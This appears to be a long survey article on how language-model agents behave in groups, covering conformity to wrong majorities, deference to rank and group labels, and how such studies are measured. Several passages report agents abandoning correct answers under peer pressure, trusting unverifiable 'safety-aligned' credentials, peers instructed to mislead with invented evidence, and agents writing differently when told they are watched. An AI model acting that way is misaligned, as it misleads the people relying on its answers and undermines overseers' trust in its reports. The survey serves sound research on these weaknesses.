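# Social behaviours of language-model agents in groups: deference, coalitions and performance for an audience

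## Language-model agents in groups and the human behaviour they are compared with

A language-model agent is a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) run by a program that gives it instructions, a record of what has happened so far and often some tools, so that it can take several steps by itself. Several agents that read one another's messages or act in a shared setting form a multi-agent system. Companies and researchers use these systems to write software, do research and debate questions before answering them. The agents often behave in ways familiar from human groups. Some drop a correct answer when all the others give a wrong one. Others defer to whoever has the most senior job title, form alliances, or write one thing for an audience and another in notes that the prompt describes as private.

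Social scientists studied these behaviours in people for decades before anyone could study them in software, and many experiments on agents adapt the designs of those earlier studies. Verbs such as "defer" and "conform" describe patterns in what the agents write. In *Generative Agents*, Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) describe agents that go to work and plan parties, and likewise caution that this wording is shorthand and does not imply human-like agency.

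### What an agent reads, and who reads whom

The language model at the centre of an agent takes in text and produces more text. It keeps nothing from one call to the next, so the program calling it has to supply everything the agent needs each time. The text usually begins with the system prompt, which contains standing instructions from whoever set the agent up. These may include a persona, a role or identity such as "a school principal". The message history follows, along with the results of any tools the agent has used, such as a web search. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi, 2026) used this arrangement to simulate talk between people of unequal rank, with fourteen pairs of roles such as a principal and a teacher or a head chef and a sous chef.

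When one agent finishes its turn, the program copies the text into the other agent's history and calls the model again. In a plain conversation, this is the only connection between the two. An agent therefore sees a group only as text with names or labels attached, which makes some experiments very easy to run. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) tested what a model does when everybody disagrees with it by giving it a question together with seven identical wrong answers from peers. An experimenter can write such answers beforehand, much as a psychologist coaches actors for an experiment.

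Developers connect agents in several ways. In a debate, every agent answers the same question, reads the others' answers and answers again. Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026), in *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, ran debates in which four agents with identical instructions argued for ten rounds about whether artificial intelligence has consciousness, producing 40 messages per session. In a team with a coordinator, one agent receives the user's request, splits it into parts, sends the parts to worker agents and combines their results. The workers may never see one another's messages, and if the coordinator drops a worker's objection, the user never learns of it. In an open forum, any agent can post or reply without an assigned turn, and the software determines which posts each agent sees.

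These arrangements put different pressures on an agent. A debater faces all its peers at once, a worker in a team mostly faces a superior, and a forum poster writes for a crowd of unknown size.

### Why human habits might appear

Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of human writing. That writing has many examples of bosses and trainees, committees that compromise, allies who fall out, and officials who say one thing in public and another to their friends. A model that predicts such text well must have learned something about how a trainee answers a senior colleague. Barkett (2026), in *Status Hierarchies in Language Models*, gives this as the reason to expect that agents might sort themselves by rank.

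A second possible explanation is the later training, in which developers tune models to follow instructions and give answers that raters prefer. This may make an agent agreeable towards other agents as well as users. Training data may also affect the experiments themselves. Textbooks often retell the classic studies of conformity and obedience, so a model has very likely been trained on descriptions of them, and an agent that acts like the people in a famous study may be reproducing those descriptions.

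Research on whole groups of agents took off with Park and colleagues. An earlier project had used a language model to invent the users of an online forum and their threads, but those users had no memory. Park and colleagues placed 25 agents in a small simulated town, Smallville, and gave each a one-paragraph description of its job and relationships. Everything that an agent observed went into a "memory stream", a dated list of plain sentences. The list soon grew too long for the model to read, so before each action the program scored every memory on recency, importance and relevance, scaled each of these to lie between 0 and 1, and added them up:

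score = recency + importance + relevance

The agent scored its memories on recency, importance and relevance, and read only the top-scoring ones. Recency decayed by a factor of 0.995 for every game hour since the agent last used the memory. The model rated importance from 1 to 10, and relevance measured how close the memory was in meaning to the current situation. Two or three times a day, the agent also drew general conclusions from recent events and stored these as new memories.

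Park and colleagues told one agent, Isabella, that it wanted to hold a Valentine's Day party. Two game days later, 13 of the 25 agents knew of the party, and 5 of the 12 that had heard of it from others turned up. Of the seven absentees, three cited other commitments and four expressed interest but had made no plan to come. The share of agent pairs that knew of each other rose from 0.167 to 0.74. Isabella rarely refused other agents' suggestions, even those that didn't suit its character, such as a Shakespeare reading or a professional networking event, and over time it adopted their interests. Park and colleagues suspected that the cause was instruction tuning, the training that makes a model follow requests.

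The researchers measured how believable the agents were. A hundred human judges ranked the agents' interview answers against answers that crowdworkers had written in character, and preferred the agents' answers. This does not show that the town behaved as 25 real people would, since no human town served as a comparison. Later researchers drew their human comparisons from laboratory psychology experiments.

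### The human studies that agent experiments copy

The most copied design comes from Asch (1955), *Opinions and Social Pressure*. A student sat among six to eight others, and each person said aloud which of three lines matched a fourth. The others were working with Asch, and on 12 of the 18 rounds they all gave the same wrong answer. People who do this task alone err less than 1% of the time. Asch's 123 subjects went along with the wrong majority in 36.8% of their answers, although about a quarter of them never did. Soffer and colleagues cite Asch's 1951 report, in which subjects went along roughly 32% of the time against a unanimous majority and 5.5% of the time when a single ally gave the right answer.

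Subjects erred 3.6% of the time against one opponent, 13.6% against two and 31.8% against three, but larger majorities barely changed the error rate. Asch also asked subjects why they had yielded. Some had concluded that the others must be right, which psychologists now call informational conformity. Others went along to avoid spoiling the results or to hide what they took to be a defect in themselves. This is closer to normative conformity, in which a person follows the group to fit in.

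Asch's result has held up fairly well. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the experiment in Bern with 210 participants and found an error rate of 33%, which fell to 25% when correct answers earned money. With political opinions in place of lines, conformity was 38%. They also cite an analysis of 44 close replications in which the average was 25%, so Asch's 32% is a reasonable benchmark for people but probably a high one. Lönnqvist (2026), in *Manufacturing Pessimism*, emphasises instead that about 68% of the answers Asch's subjects gave under pressure were independent.

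In *Knowing what to think by knowing who you are*, Abrams, Wetherell and colleagues (1990) tested whether conformity depends on who the majority is. According to InThinking's *Abrams et al (1990)*, a teaching summary of the study, fifty psychology students judged line lengths alongside three confederates, who posed either as fellow psychology students (the in-group) or as students of ancient history (the out-group). The confederates gave a wrong answer on nine of the 18 rounds. Subjects who answered aloud followed the in-group on an average of 5.23 of those nine rounds (58%) and the out-group on 0.75 (8%).

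Retellings of this experiment tend to omit two details. First, among subjects who wrote their answers down privately, the gap nearly closed, to 3.00 rounds against 2.33, which was not a significant difference. Group membership therefore chiefly changed what people were willing to say in front of the others. Second, Soffer and colleagues describe conformity as rising from a neutral 32% to 58%, but in InThinking's account 32% is the average over all four conditions (138 conforming answers out of 432), all of which included group labels. The contrast between 58% and 8% is sound, but the size of the rise from a neutral baseline is unknown.

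The gap can be much smaller than 50 points. *Peer influence*, a brain-imaging study in which people estimated numbers of dots, reports that their judgments matched an in-group member's estimate in 67.8% of trials and an out-group member's in 65.4%.

Obedience to authority differs from agreement with peers, and the human comparison for it is Stanley Milgram's 1963 experiment. An experimenter told 40 men to give a "learner" in another room stronger and stronger electric shocks for wrong answers. The shocks were fake and the learner was an actor, but 26 of the men (65%) continued to the last switch, marked 450 volts. Lönnqvist reviews archival work showing that Milgram adjusted the procedure until it produced high compliance and that many participants doubted the shocks were real. The experiment still shows that people will do a great deal because an experimenter tells them to, but it is a much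 weaker measure of how many would knowingly harm a stranger. The equivalent for agents is a harmful request from a persona of higher rank, which Vijjini and colleagues test.

Rank can also influence people when no one gives orders. Expectation states theory, developed by the sociologist Joseph Berger and colleagues, starts from the observation that groups of supposed equals quickly become unequal along lines of gender, race or occupation, even when these are irrelevant to the task. In Barkett's summary, members expect better work from someone with a visible marker of status. They give that person more chances to speak and judge their contributions more favourably, so the person gains influence and appears to confirm the expectation.

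Berger's 1972 experiment isolated the first step. Pairs of Air Force enlisted men sat apart, and the experimenters led each man to believe that his partner held a different rank. The men judged whether rectangles contained more black or more white, a task so ambiguous that either answer was about equally likely. Each man chose, saw his partner's choice and chose again. The experiment measured how often he kept his first answer when the two disagreed. The theory predicts that he does so less often when he believes his partner outranks him. Barkett's version for agents replaces the rectangles with film reviews and, unlike the original, uses credentials that are relevant to the task. This makes deference easier to defend as sensible, since an expert in judging the tone of a text might well be right about a review.

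The last two ideas come from theory and observation, and give no percentage to compare with the agents' results. The sociologist Erving Goffman argued in *The Presentation of Self in Everyday Life* (1959) that people manage the impression they make, and do so differently on a "front stage", where an audience is watching, than on a "back stage", where it is not. A waiter may be polite to guests in the dining room and rude about them in the kitchen. Covas and Hidalgo Toledo base their experiment on this contrast, telling some agents that university researchers are evaluating them and others that nobody is watching.

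In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran described a kind of performance he called "preference falsification", which means misstating what one wants because of social pressure. It can make a group appear united behind something most of its members dislike, and a very small change can end that appearance. Suppose that all ten members of a committee dislike a plan, but each will object only once enough others have. The first will object alone, the second and third need two other objectors, the fourth needs three, and so on up to the tenth, who needs nine. The first member objects and nobody follows. If the second member needed only one other objector, the second would follow the first, then the third would object, then the fourth, and so on until all ten had objected. Only one member's willingness to object would have changed, and no one's opinion of the plan.

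Researchers look for this in agents by giving each one a public channel, which the other participants read, and a private channel, which the agent is told they do not read. The researchers read both channels, so the second is private only according to the prompt.

### Instructed, suggested by a role, or neither

An agent may behave like a subordinate, a rebel or a party host for different reasons, and the same transcript can mean different things depending on the prompt. Sometimes the instructions specify the behaviour. A user of Smallville could address an agent as its "inner voice", and when the voice told the agent John Lin to stand in the local election, it decided to run. This is evidence that the model follows instructions, but very little evidence of ambition.

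In other cases the prompt assigns a role and the model behaves in the way that usually goes with it. Barkett describes one agent as a "senior expert and team leader" and its partner as a "junior trainee". Both are also told that considering a partner's judgment is worthwhile. If both agents run on the same model and receive this same instruction, a difference in how often they give way must come from the descriptions of rank.

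Behaviour counts as unprompted when nothing in the prompt asks for it or hints at it. Isabella's slow adoption of its neighbours' interests is a mild example. Soffer and colleagues recount a more striking one from a recent security incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which agents began calling themselves "the swarm" or "the collective".

The boundaries are not sharp. Soffer and colleagues tell a model only that it belongs to Group Blue and that others belong to Group Blue or Group Green. The wording does not mention loyalty, but anyone who has read a little psychology or seen teams compete at school could guess that members are expected to favour their own group.

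Experimenters' instructions may also have produced the behaviour reported in research on people. In the Stanford Prison Experiment, students played guards and prisoners, and the published conclusion was that the guards' aggression followed naturally from wearing the uniform. Lönnqvist cites archival evidence that the researchers had coached the guards to create fear, boredom and powerlessness. A later study for the BBC did not coach its guards, and coercion did not take hold. The effect of instructions is easier to check with agents, because an experimenter who suspects that a line in the prompt produced the behaviour can delete the line and run the same agents again.

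## How social behaviour among agents is measured

Researchers mostly use four study designs, and results from one often do not carry over to another. The design also affects how much researchers can learn by rerunning agents with an altered prompt.

### Four designs

The most controlled design puts one real model among scripted peers, as Soffer and colleagues did with their seven identical wrong answers. The experimenter controls how many peers there are, what they say and whether they all agree, and varies one of these at a time. Apart from random variation between runs, any difference in the model's answers must come from that change. The conformity rate measured this way depends on the transcript as well as the model. In *Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026), three scripted peers asserted the same wrong answer to factual questions that the model had just answered correctly. Qwen3.5-4B, a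 small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, adopted the peers' answer on 8% of the questions. When the researchers replaced the model's own earlier answer in the transcript with the words "answer submitted", the rate rose to 89%.

Scripted peers never reply or change their minds, so this design cannot show what a group of agents would do. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), an audit of published agent simulations, repeated an earlier experiment in which an agent read a tally of how many peers had picked each answer, but replaced the tally with a round-table discussion. The odds that an agent changed its answer fell by a factor of about 1.5.

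In free interaction, every participant is a real agent. This design can show whether a group converges, splits or finds better answers than its members would alone, but causes are much harder to identify. If an agent changes its position after two others have spoken, either of them may have persuaded it, or it might have changed anyway.

A two-channel study collects a public and a private answer from the same agent at the same point in a conversation. *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (2026) applies this method to debates. Because both answers follow the same history, a difference in knowledge cannot explain a gap between them, but the request for a private answer might. Off-the-record remarks in fiction and journalism usually depart from the official line, so a model asked to write one may make it different to fit that pattern.

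Ni and Zou read a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to each word, instead of asking it what it believes. Each of their questions depends on an intermediate fact that nobody states. For example, to name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands, a model has to identify Spain and then Madrid, while the scripted peers all answer Rome. Among Qwen3.5-4B agents that adopted their peers' answer, the original intermediate fact still ranked among the 100 most strongly represented words 85 percentage points more often than an unrelated control. The gap was 22 to 24 points in two other models. It was only 3 points in Llama-3.1-8B, but rose to 25 when the researchers hid that model's earlier answer. An agent can therefore state the majority's answer while still computing the premise of its own, so counting stated positions can overstate agreement. This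 doesn't show that the agent privately believes the answer is Madrid, because a model can work out "Spain" from the question alone.

Log coding suits groups that run for thousands of steps and produce more text than anyone can read. A person or, more often, another language model tags the logs from a fixed list. *TerraLingua* (2026), a simulated world whose agents forage, trade and die, uses event tags for what happens in a single step, behaviour tags for activity that lasts several steps, and a third set for patterns that appear only over a long stretch, such as specialisation or hierarchy. The coder can tag one agent's log or a group's pooled log, and researchers compare the number of tags per agent or per group across conditions. Log coding can pick up behaviour that nobody designed an experiment to find, but coders may apply the tags loosely. One message that *TerraLingua* gives as an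 example of forming a coalition is little more than a greeting and an offer to explore together.

### When a changed answer counts as conformity

Suppose that a model answers 100 questions correctly, then sees its peers agree on a wrong answer to each, and switches to that answer on 20. This 20% rate may overstate conformity, because language models often change an answer when simply asked again. If the researcher repeats the questions without any peers and the model makes the same switch on eight of those 20, peer influence accounts for at most 12 of the 20 percentage points. It may account for fewer, because the model might have switched on some of the other 12 questions after a second or third repetition.

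Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) applied this kind of control to answers from real agents in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*. Five copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answered 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. The researchers kept 1,040 questions on which the copies disagreed, giving 5,200 agent-question pairs. Starting from its first answer each time, every agent then answered again under three separate conditions: alone, after seeing its peers' answers, and after seeing those answers with the reasoning behind them.

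Agents changed 37.0% of their answers when alone, 46.9% when they saw their peers' answers and 50.6% when they also saw the reasoning. Without the figure for agents alone, a researcher could easily have attributed all these changes to social influence. Hao and colleagues use "strict conformity" only for cases where an agent keeps its answer when alone but switches to a peer's answer after seeing it. This happened in 960 (29.3%) of the 3,277 pairs where the agent kept its answer when alone.

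Those 960 pairs make up 18.5% of all 5,200, but the overall rate of change rose by only ten points when peers appeared, mainly because another 581 pairs changed when alone but kept their answer when peers were visible. Some of these agents may have found support among their peers, and others may have kept their answer by chance. In a separate check, identical calls to the model disagreed on 22.4% of pairs of answers, so some of the 960 changes are probably noise too, and 29.3% is likely somewhat too high.

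Conformity in this sense was not always harmful. Of the 960 moves, 349 went from wrong to right, 295 from right to wrong and 316 from one wrong answer to another. The outcome depended heavily on whether a peer had the right answer, and 49.2% of the agents whose answers were wrong and stable alone had no such peer. A majority vote was correct on 77.35% of all 4,900 questions both when agents had read one another's reasoning and when they had only reconsidered alone, but reconsidering alone took far less text.

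The share of answers that changed without any peers ranged from 11.9% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 74.1% for Qwen3-Plus, so for Qwen3-Plus a raw count of changed answers is a very poor measure of peer influence. A neutral request to answer again changed 8.8% of answers, while an explicit request to reconsider changed 16.7%, so a fair control has to use the same request that the agent receives alongside its peers' answers.

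### Whether a group is more than its members

Counting how often agents change their answers can miss coordination in which agents make different contributions that fit together. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tested for this with a guessing game. Ten agents each name a whole number from 0 to 50, and the sum has to match a hidden target. They cannot talk, see one another's guesses or know the group's size, and after each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If all ten guess alike, the total is always a multiple of ten, so a group with a target of 253 swings between 250 and 260. To reach 253, some agents have to change their guesses while others keep theirs.

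Riedl's test uses mutual information, written I(X; Y), which measures how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. The main score is

S = I(group's error now; group's error next round) − sum over agents of I(agent's guess now; group's error next round)

A positive S means that the group's current error gives more information about its next error than the individual guesses do when the information from each is added up. Suppose there are two agents, and the next total is too high exactly when both have guessed on the same side. The odds are even for anyone who knows only one guess, so the outcome can be predicted only from both together. A second score measures this kind of joint information in pairs of agents, and a third measures how well any three agents' guesses predict the group's next error. Small samples can give positive scores by chance, so Riedl compared each score with scores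 from shuffled versions of the same data.

Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents under each of three prompts. The plain prompt contained the rules and advice to guess the midpoint of the remaining range. The persona prompt added a short biography for each agent. The third prompt, for theory of mind (reasoning about what others think), kept the biographies and added instructions to consider what others might guess and to complement the group.

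The main score was positive on average under all three prompts, but only about 3.5% of groups were individually significant at the 5% level. That is no more than chance would produce, so the evidence comes from pooling the groups. Three agents' guesses predicted the group's next error only under the theory-of-mind prompt. Agents under that prompt also settled into more distinct roles, with some consistently guessing higher than others, but their groups did not succeed significantly more often.

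The pairwise score is harder to interpret. It was significant in 37% of plain groups and 44% of persona groups but only 18% of theory-of-mind groups. When Riedl divided the guesses into finer categories and used a stricter baseline, only the theory-of-mind condition had a significant score. Riedl prefers the stricter baseline, but the conclusion is not yet secure because it reverses with the choice of baseline. The theory-of-mind prompt also tells agents to make complementary guesses, so they are following an instruction when they coordinate.

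Riedl repeated the game with four other models, using 100 groups per condition. The share of groups that hit the target was as follows:

| Model | Plain | Persona | Theory of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 14% | 5.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 53% | 59% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% | 75% | 71% |
| Qwen3-235B | 51% | 71% | 58% |

Success was higher with personas in all four models, but in three of them it fell back with the theory-of-mind instruction. Most groups of the small Llama model never stopped overshooting and undershooting. Qwen3 agents got stuck in long loops of reasoning about what the others might be doing, so Riedl added a line telling them to repeat their last guess if this happened. One pooled version of the main test was significant for Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3 but not for Gemini, the most successful of the four, so a high score on the test is a poor guide to how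 well a group performs.

### Language models as judges

Log coding depends on whoever applies the labels, and this is usually a language model. Researchers check its labels against people's, often with Cohen's kappa. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of boundary violations by coding agents, gives the standard definition:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two raters would agree if each assigned labels at random but used each label as often as they do now. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The correction matters most when a behaviour is rare, because two raters who almost always answer "no" will agree most of the time regardless of what they are rating. In *Grounded Deliberations Help Multi-Robot Teams Collaborate on High-Stakes Tasks* (2026), two model judges agreed 80% of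 the time on whether wrong reasoning had caused a failure, but kappa was only 0.17, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 76% agreement.

Some model judges agree well with people. For signs of deception in game logs, *Lies We Can See* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.71 between people and a model, compared with 0.79 between two people. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), a model's labels for conversations among agents matched the majority of four experts at 0.51 to 0.73, depending on the label. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) found much less agreement between a model and a person, at 0.43 for retrieving information, 0.22 for planning and 0.14 for reasoning, but it used only eight logs. A judge that is reliable on one label may be close to useless on another, so each label needs to be checked separately.

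Human ratings are not always a reliable standard either. In *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors* (2026), human raters' counts of these behaviours correlated with one another at only about 0.44 to 0.52, and a model judge did about as well.

Agreement between models is weaker evidence than agreement with people, since models with similar training may share mistakes. In *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (2026), three models using the same codebook agreed with one another at kappas of 0.67 to 0.70. In *The PIMMUR Principles*, by contrast, six models judged whether the prompts of published simulations steered agents towards a result, and GPT-5.6 flagged 72% of them while Gemini-3.7 flagged 27%. The models' average kappa with the human verdict was 0.49, partly because they objected to ordinary personality descriptions that people accepted.

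### Wording, copies and repeats

The six models flagged 50.6% of prompts on average. These problems also affect that figure, but individual cases are clear enough. In one simulation of fake news, the prompt included an instruction for agents to show confirmation bias. When the auditors deleted it, the share of agents that believed the news fell from 56% to 33%.

Many studies also use the same model for every agent. Hao and colleagues' five copies of GPT-4o gave the same answer to about 79% of the questions before any contact, so consensus in such a group comes partly from the shared model. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, encountered a subtler form of this problem when testing for false consensus, the human tendency to overestimate how many others share one's preferences. The model estimated that modest majorities would agree with it, which would be plausible for people,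 but the "others" were further runs of the same model and mostly chose alike. The agents therefore seemed to underestimate agreement by 3.8 to 18.5 points, the reverse of the human effect.

Studies often repeat each condition only a few times, partly because long runs are expensive. A run with 20 agents and thousands of messages is in one respect a single observation, because an early quarrel or lucky find can shape everything that follows. With five runs per condition, as in *TerraLingua*, one or two unusual runs could account for a difference between conditions.

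A model may also refuse to take part. Bose asked gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to divide points between two arbitrary groups, a standard test of in-group favouritism. In one version of the test, the model refused 23.8% of the time without a persona but about 2% of the time with either of two personas. Any comparison of favouritism across these conditions therefore uses samples with different shares of responses missing. Bose's software at first classified the refusals as unreadable output because it did not recognise their curly apostrophes.

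### Experiments that a model recognises

To test whether agents merely reproduce textbook accounts of Asch's experiment, Bose ran the line task with scripted peers under two prompts. One described a routine group task, and the other said that the agent was taking part in a replication of the Asch conformity experiment. gpt-oss-120B never followed the majority under the first prompt but did so in 83.3% of trials under the second, sometimes stating the correct line before writing that it would go along with the group. When Bose replaced the lines with strings of invented symbols, the rate under the second prompt was 39.2%. Two Llama models hardly ever conformed under either prompt.

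Naming the experiment is a strong hint, since the word "conformity" is almost an instruction to conform. Bose did not test whether a false label would have the same effect. The result without the name is perhaps more informative, because the task was still the textbook one and no model followed the majority. Even if the models recognised the task, that was not enough to reproduce the famous finding. Models can also conform without a label. Ni and Zou's prompts described agents completing factual statements together, and their four models still gave in on 8% to 90% of questions.

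Models often recognise what a study is testing. *The PIMMUR Principles* reports that six recent models, given the available instructions from 576 published simulation studies, correctly identified the aim in 65.2% of cases. The figure was about 84% for studies of conformity and peer influence. An earlier pilot with older models and 39 papers gave 50.8%, so the problem may be growing, although the samples differ.

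A model that can name a study's aim when asked will not necessarily act on it, but there are signs that models did so in a simulation of friendships and enmities. Agents read a full list of who liked whom, and 60.7% of trios ended in one of the patterns predicted by balance theory, such as two friends with a common enemy. Agents often cited the theory in their reasoning. When the auditors made agents work out the relationships from conversation, the share fell to 34.4%. The redesign also removed information the agents could have used, so recognition of the study's aim may explain only part of the drop.

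## Yielding to a majority of other agents

Conformity rates vary widely between studies, and the range of tasks and models that Soffer and colleagues used helps to explain why. They tested 12 open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. One of the nine tasks was a text version of Asch's line-comparison task, with the lines drawn as rows of equals signs. Four tested knowledge, mostly of science, and four needed several steps of deduction.

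Each model first answered a question alone, and the researchers kept only the questions it got right. The model then saw the question again in a fresh prompt, with no record of its earlier answer. This time the prompt also contained the seven peers' identical wrong answers, without any reasons. The measure was

conformity rate = trials where the model gave the majority's wrong answer / all scored trials

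The average rate was 13.3%. Llama-3.2-3B, the smallest model, reached 40.8%, but no other model exceeded 16.9%. Hao and colleagues found that many changes would have happened without peers. That is less of a concern here because Soffer and colleagues set each model to always pick its most probable answer, so repeating an identical prompt should rarely change the result.

### Group labels

The researchers then told each model which group it belonged to and labelled its peers, using three sets of labels. The first was Group Blue and Group Green, with no explanation of what the groups were. Psychologists call these minimal groups, and people tend to favour their own group even when the division is meaningless. The second set described the model as an AI assistant and its peers as AI assistants or human participants. The third used model families, so a Llama model faced peers labelled Llama or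 GPT. The peers' answers were equally wrong in every case.

| Labels | Wrong majority from the model's own group | Wrong majority from the other group |
|---|---|---|
| Blue and Green | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| AI and human | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| Model family | 16.4% | 6.9% |
| Average | 16.7% | 7.6% |

The models followed unlabelled peers 13.3% of the time, their own group slightly more often, and the other group much less often. The increase for the model's own family was statistically significant only when Llama-3.2-3B, which conformed less under every label, was excluded. The least informative label reduced conformity the most.

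Human majorities were the exception, since 11.8% is not significantly below the baseline. Soffer and colleagues offer two explanations. Developers train models to take human input seriously, which may offset the models' usual tendency to give outsiders less weight. Alternatively, the models may already have assumed that the unlabelled "participants" in a study were people, so the human label added no information. The second explanation is simpler and doesn't require models to give humans special weight. Either way, the models followed a wrong majority of AI assistants more often than a wrong majority of people.

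### One correct peer

A single ally nearly eliminated conformity among Asch's subjects but had very little effect on the models. With no labels, replacing one of the seven wrong peers with a correct one left average conformity at 14.1%. Five models conformed more with an ally than without, while the four with at least 27 billion parameters conformed slightly less.

Further allies reduced conformity, but smaller models needed several. Among the six models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, conformity was 10.4% with no allies and 11.5% with two. It fell to 6.0% with three and 2.9% with four, when the correct peers outnumbered the wrong ones. These models seem to have responded to the number of peers giving each answer. The four largest models conformed less with each added ally, falling from 7.1% to 1.3% with three.

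Once the peers had labels, an ally's effect depended heavily on its group. An ally from the same group as the wrong majority changed almost nothing. When the majority came from the model's own group, adding an ally from the other group raised conformity from 16.7% to 21.4%. An ally from the model's own group reduced conformity to an outside majority from 7.6% to 5.2%. With the AI and human labels, models followed the wrong AI majority on 20.0% of trials when one human gave the right answer, compared with 17.4% when nobody did. A human reviewer who objects after several AI reviewers have approved a change is in much the same position.

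Asking the models to reason step by step before answering halved the baseline conformity rate to 6.7%. The group effects mostly disappeared too. Conformity was 8.1% with an in-group majority and 5.6% with an out-group majority, and neither rate differed significantly from the new baseline. Small effects remained for the Blue and Green labels, and an ally from the model's own group still reduced conformity with outsiders to 3.9%. Reasoning is slower and more expensive, though, and a developer who turns it off for either reason brings the label effects back.

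Soffer and colleagues also replaced the group labels with safety credentials, describing peers as "safety-aligned" or "unaligned", or as audited or unaudited. When the prompt did not mention the model's own standing, conformity was 19.6% with a credentialed majority and 6.2% with an uncredentialed one. It reached 35.8% when a credentialed majority was wrong and the only correct peer lacked the credential. The model had no way to check these credentials. They have little to do with whether a peer can solve a logic puzzle, though they might reasonably make the peer seem more honest.

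### Being right and fitting in

None of these experiments shows whether a model follows its peers because they might be right (informational conformity) or to fit in (normative conformity). *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by using decisions with no right answer. In its example, a meeting of 20 people votes on whether to display an apple or a banana in a room. The prompt gives the model a private preference for one fruit and reports that a few colleagues prefer the other.

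The researchers then varied one sentence of the prompt, which said either that the ballot was secret or that everyone could see each member's name and vote. The colleagues' opinions were the same in both versions, and so equally informative, so any extra conformity under the named ballot had to come from the vote being visible. To measure informational conformity, the researchers instead varied what the colleagues knew. The prompt said either that they had seen the room and noted its wall colour and lighting, or that they had not.

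Four of the six models conformed more when the ballot was named. Five conformed more when the prompt added that the vote would count in their performance review, including GPT-5.1, which had barely reacted to the named ballot but conformed much more with this addition. Four conformed more when told they would keep working with the same colleagues, and five followed informed colleagues more than uninformed ones. Llama-3.1-8B did not react to any of these changes.

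This is good evidence that a social detail alone can change a model's vote, but weaker evidence of how often that would happen elsewhere. Bito and colleagues ran each condition 120 times, but most of the models were set to give nearly the same reply every time, so the runs provide much less evidence than votes from 120 people would. The model's preference also came from the prompt, and a sensible person might well give way over a piece of fruit. A model could produce the same pattern by writing what a tactful employee would do, without anything like a wish to be accepted.

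Bito and colleagues also gave the models invented minutes of earlier meetings in which others had supported one speaker. Four models followed that speaker more readily than they followed a newcomer. In another test, a different speaker merely wore the same colour of shirt as the popular one. This raised conformity in three models and lowered it in one, while the other two never conformed, so the result is tentative.

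### What changes the size of the effect

Task difficulty has the clearest effect on conformity. For each model, Soffer and colleagues ranked the tasks by how difficult they were for the other 11 models, and the model tended to conform more on the harder ones. Larger models solved more of the tasks, and those with at least 27 billion parameters exceeded 20% conformity in only two of 36 combinations of model and task.

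The selection of questions may explain some of this. Models with up to 4 billion parameters got only 48% of the line questions right when alone, with three options to choose from. If such a model knew 22% of the answers and guessed the rest, it would get another 26% right by luck. More than half of the correct answers it later gave up would then have been lucky guesses, and abandoning a guess when seven others disagree hardly shows a lack of independence.

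The number of peers matters as well. *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (Ko, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tests a representative agent that reads answers and short reasons from five peers and makes the final decision. The researchers told some peers to argue for a particular wrong answer and allowed them to invent support for it. One set of questions concerned short passages about people of different races or ethnicities. The "clear" passages contained the answer, while for the "ambiguous" ones the correct answer was that nobody could know. The table gives the representative's accuracy when it ran on GPT-4o and on o4-mini, a model that reasons before it answers. The misleading peers ran on GPT-4o in both cases.

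| Misleading peers out of five | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, clear | 99.2% | 99.0% | 97.5% | 79.2% | 59.7% | 51.6% |
| o4-mini, clear | 99.5% | 99.3% | 98.8% | 88.4% | 82.6% | 71.7% |
| GPT-4o, ambiguous | 99.0% | 98.9% | 98.7% | 88.2% | 47.4% | 23.7% |
| o4-mini, ambiguous | 99.0% | 98.8% | 98.6% | 66.8% | 54.7% | 27.8% |

One or two misleading peers barely reduced accuracy, but it fell sharply once they were a majority. Reasoning helped when the passage contained the answer. On ambiguous passages, the reasoning model o4-mini did worse than GPT-4o against three misleading peers and only slightly better against four or five, so reasoning does not reliably protect against misleading peers.

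The prompts probably make these drops look worse than they are. They told the representative to choose "based on the responses generated by other agents" and to combine everyone's views into one conclusion, so an agent that reports the majority view is partly following instructions. Soffer and colleagues' prompts contained no such instruction, and their conformity rates were far lower.

More capable peers were usually more persuasive. A representative running on Qwen2.5-7B and facing three misleading peers scored 29.9% on MMLU-Pro questions when the peers used the same model, and 22.6% when they used the larger Qwen2.5-14B. Ko and colleagues call this "perceived expertise", but the replies were only numbered and didn't identify the models that wrote them, so the effect must have come from the text itself, for example from better arguments for the wrong answer. Peers running on GPT-4o reduced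 the score only to 25.2%, and the researchers suggest that arguments in the style of an agent's own model family are more likely to persuade it. However, GPT-4o was more persuasive than Qwen2.5-14B on the social-bias questions.

A single misleading peer could also gain influence by writing more. When it wrote three paragraphs instead of one sentence, the accuracy of a Qwen2.5-14B representative fell by about ten points on passages that contained the answer and hardly changed on ambiguous ones. Three paragraphs can hold more invented evidence than one sentence, so this experiment cannot separate the effect of length from that of content.

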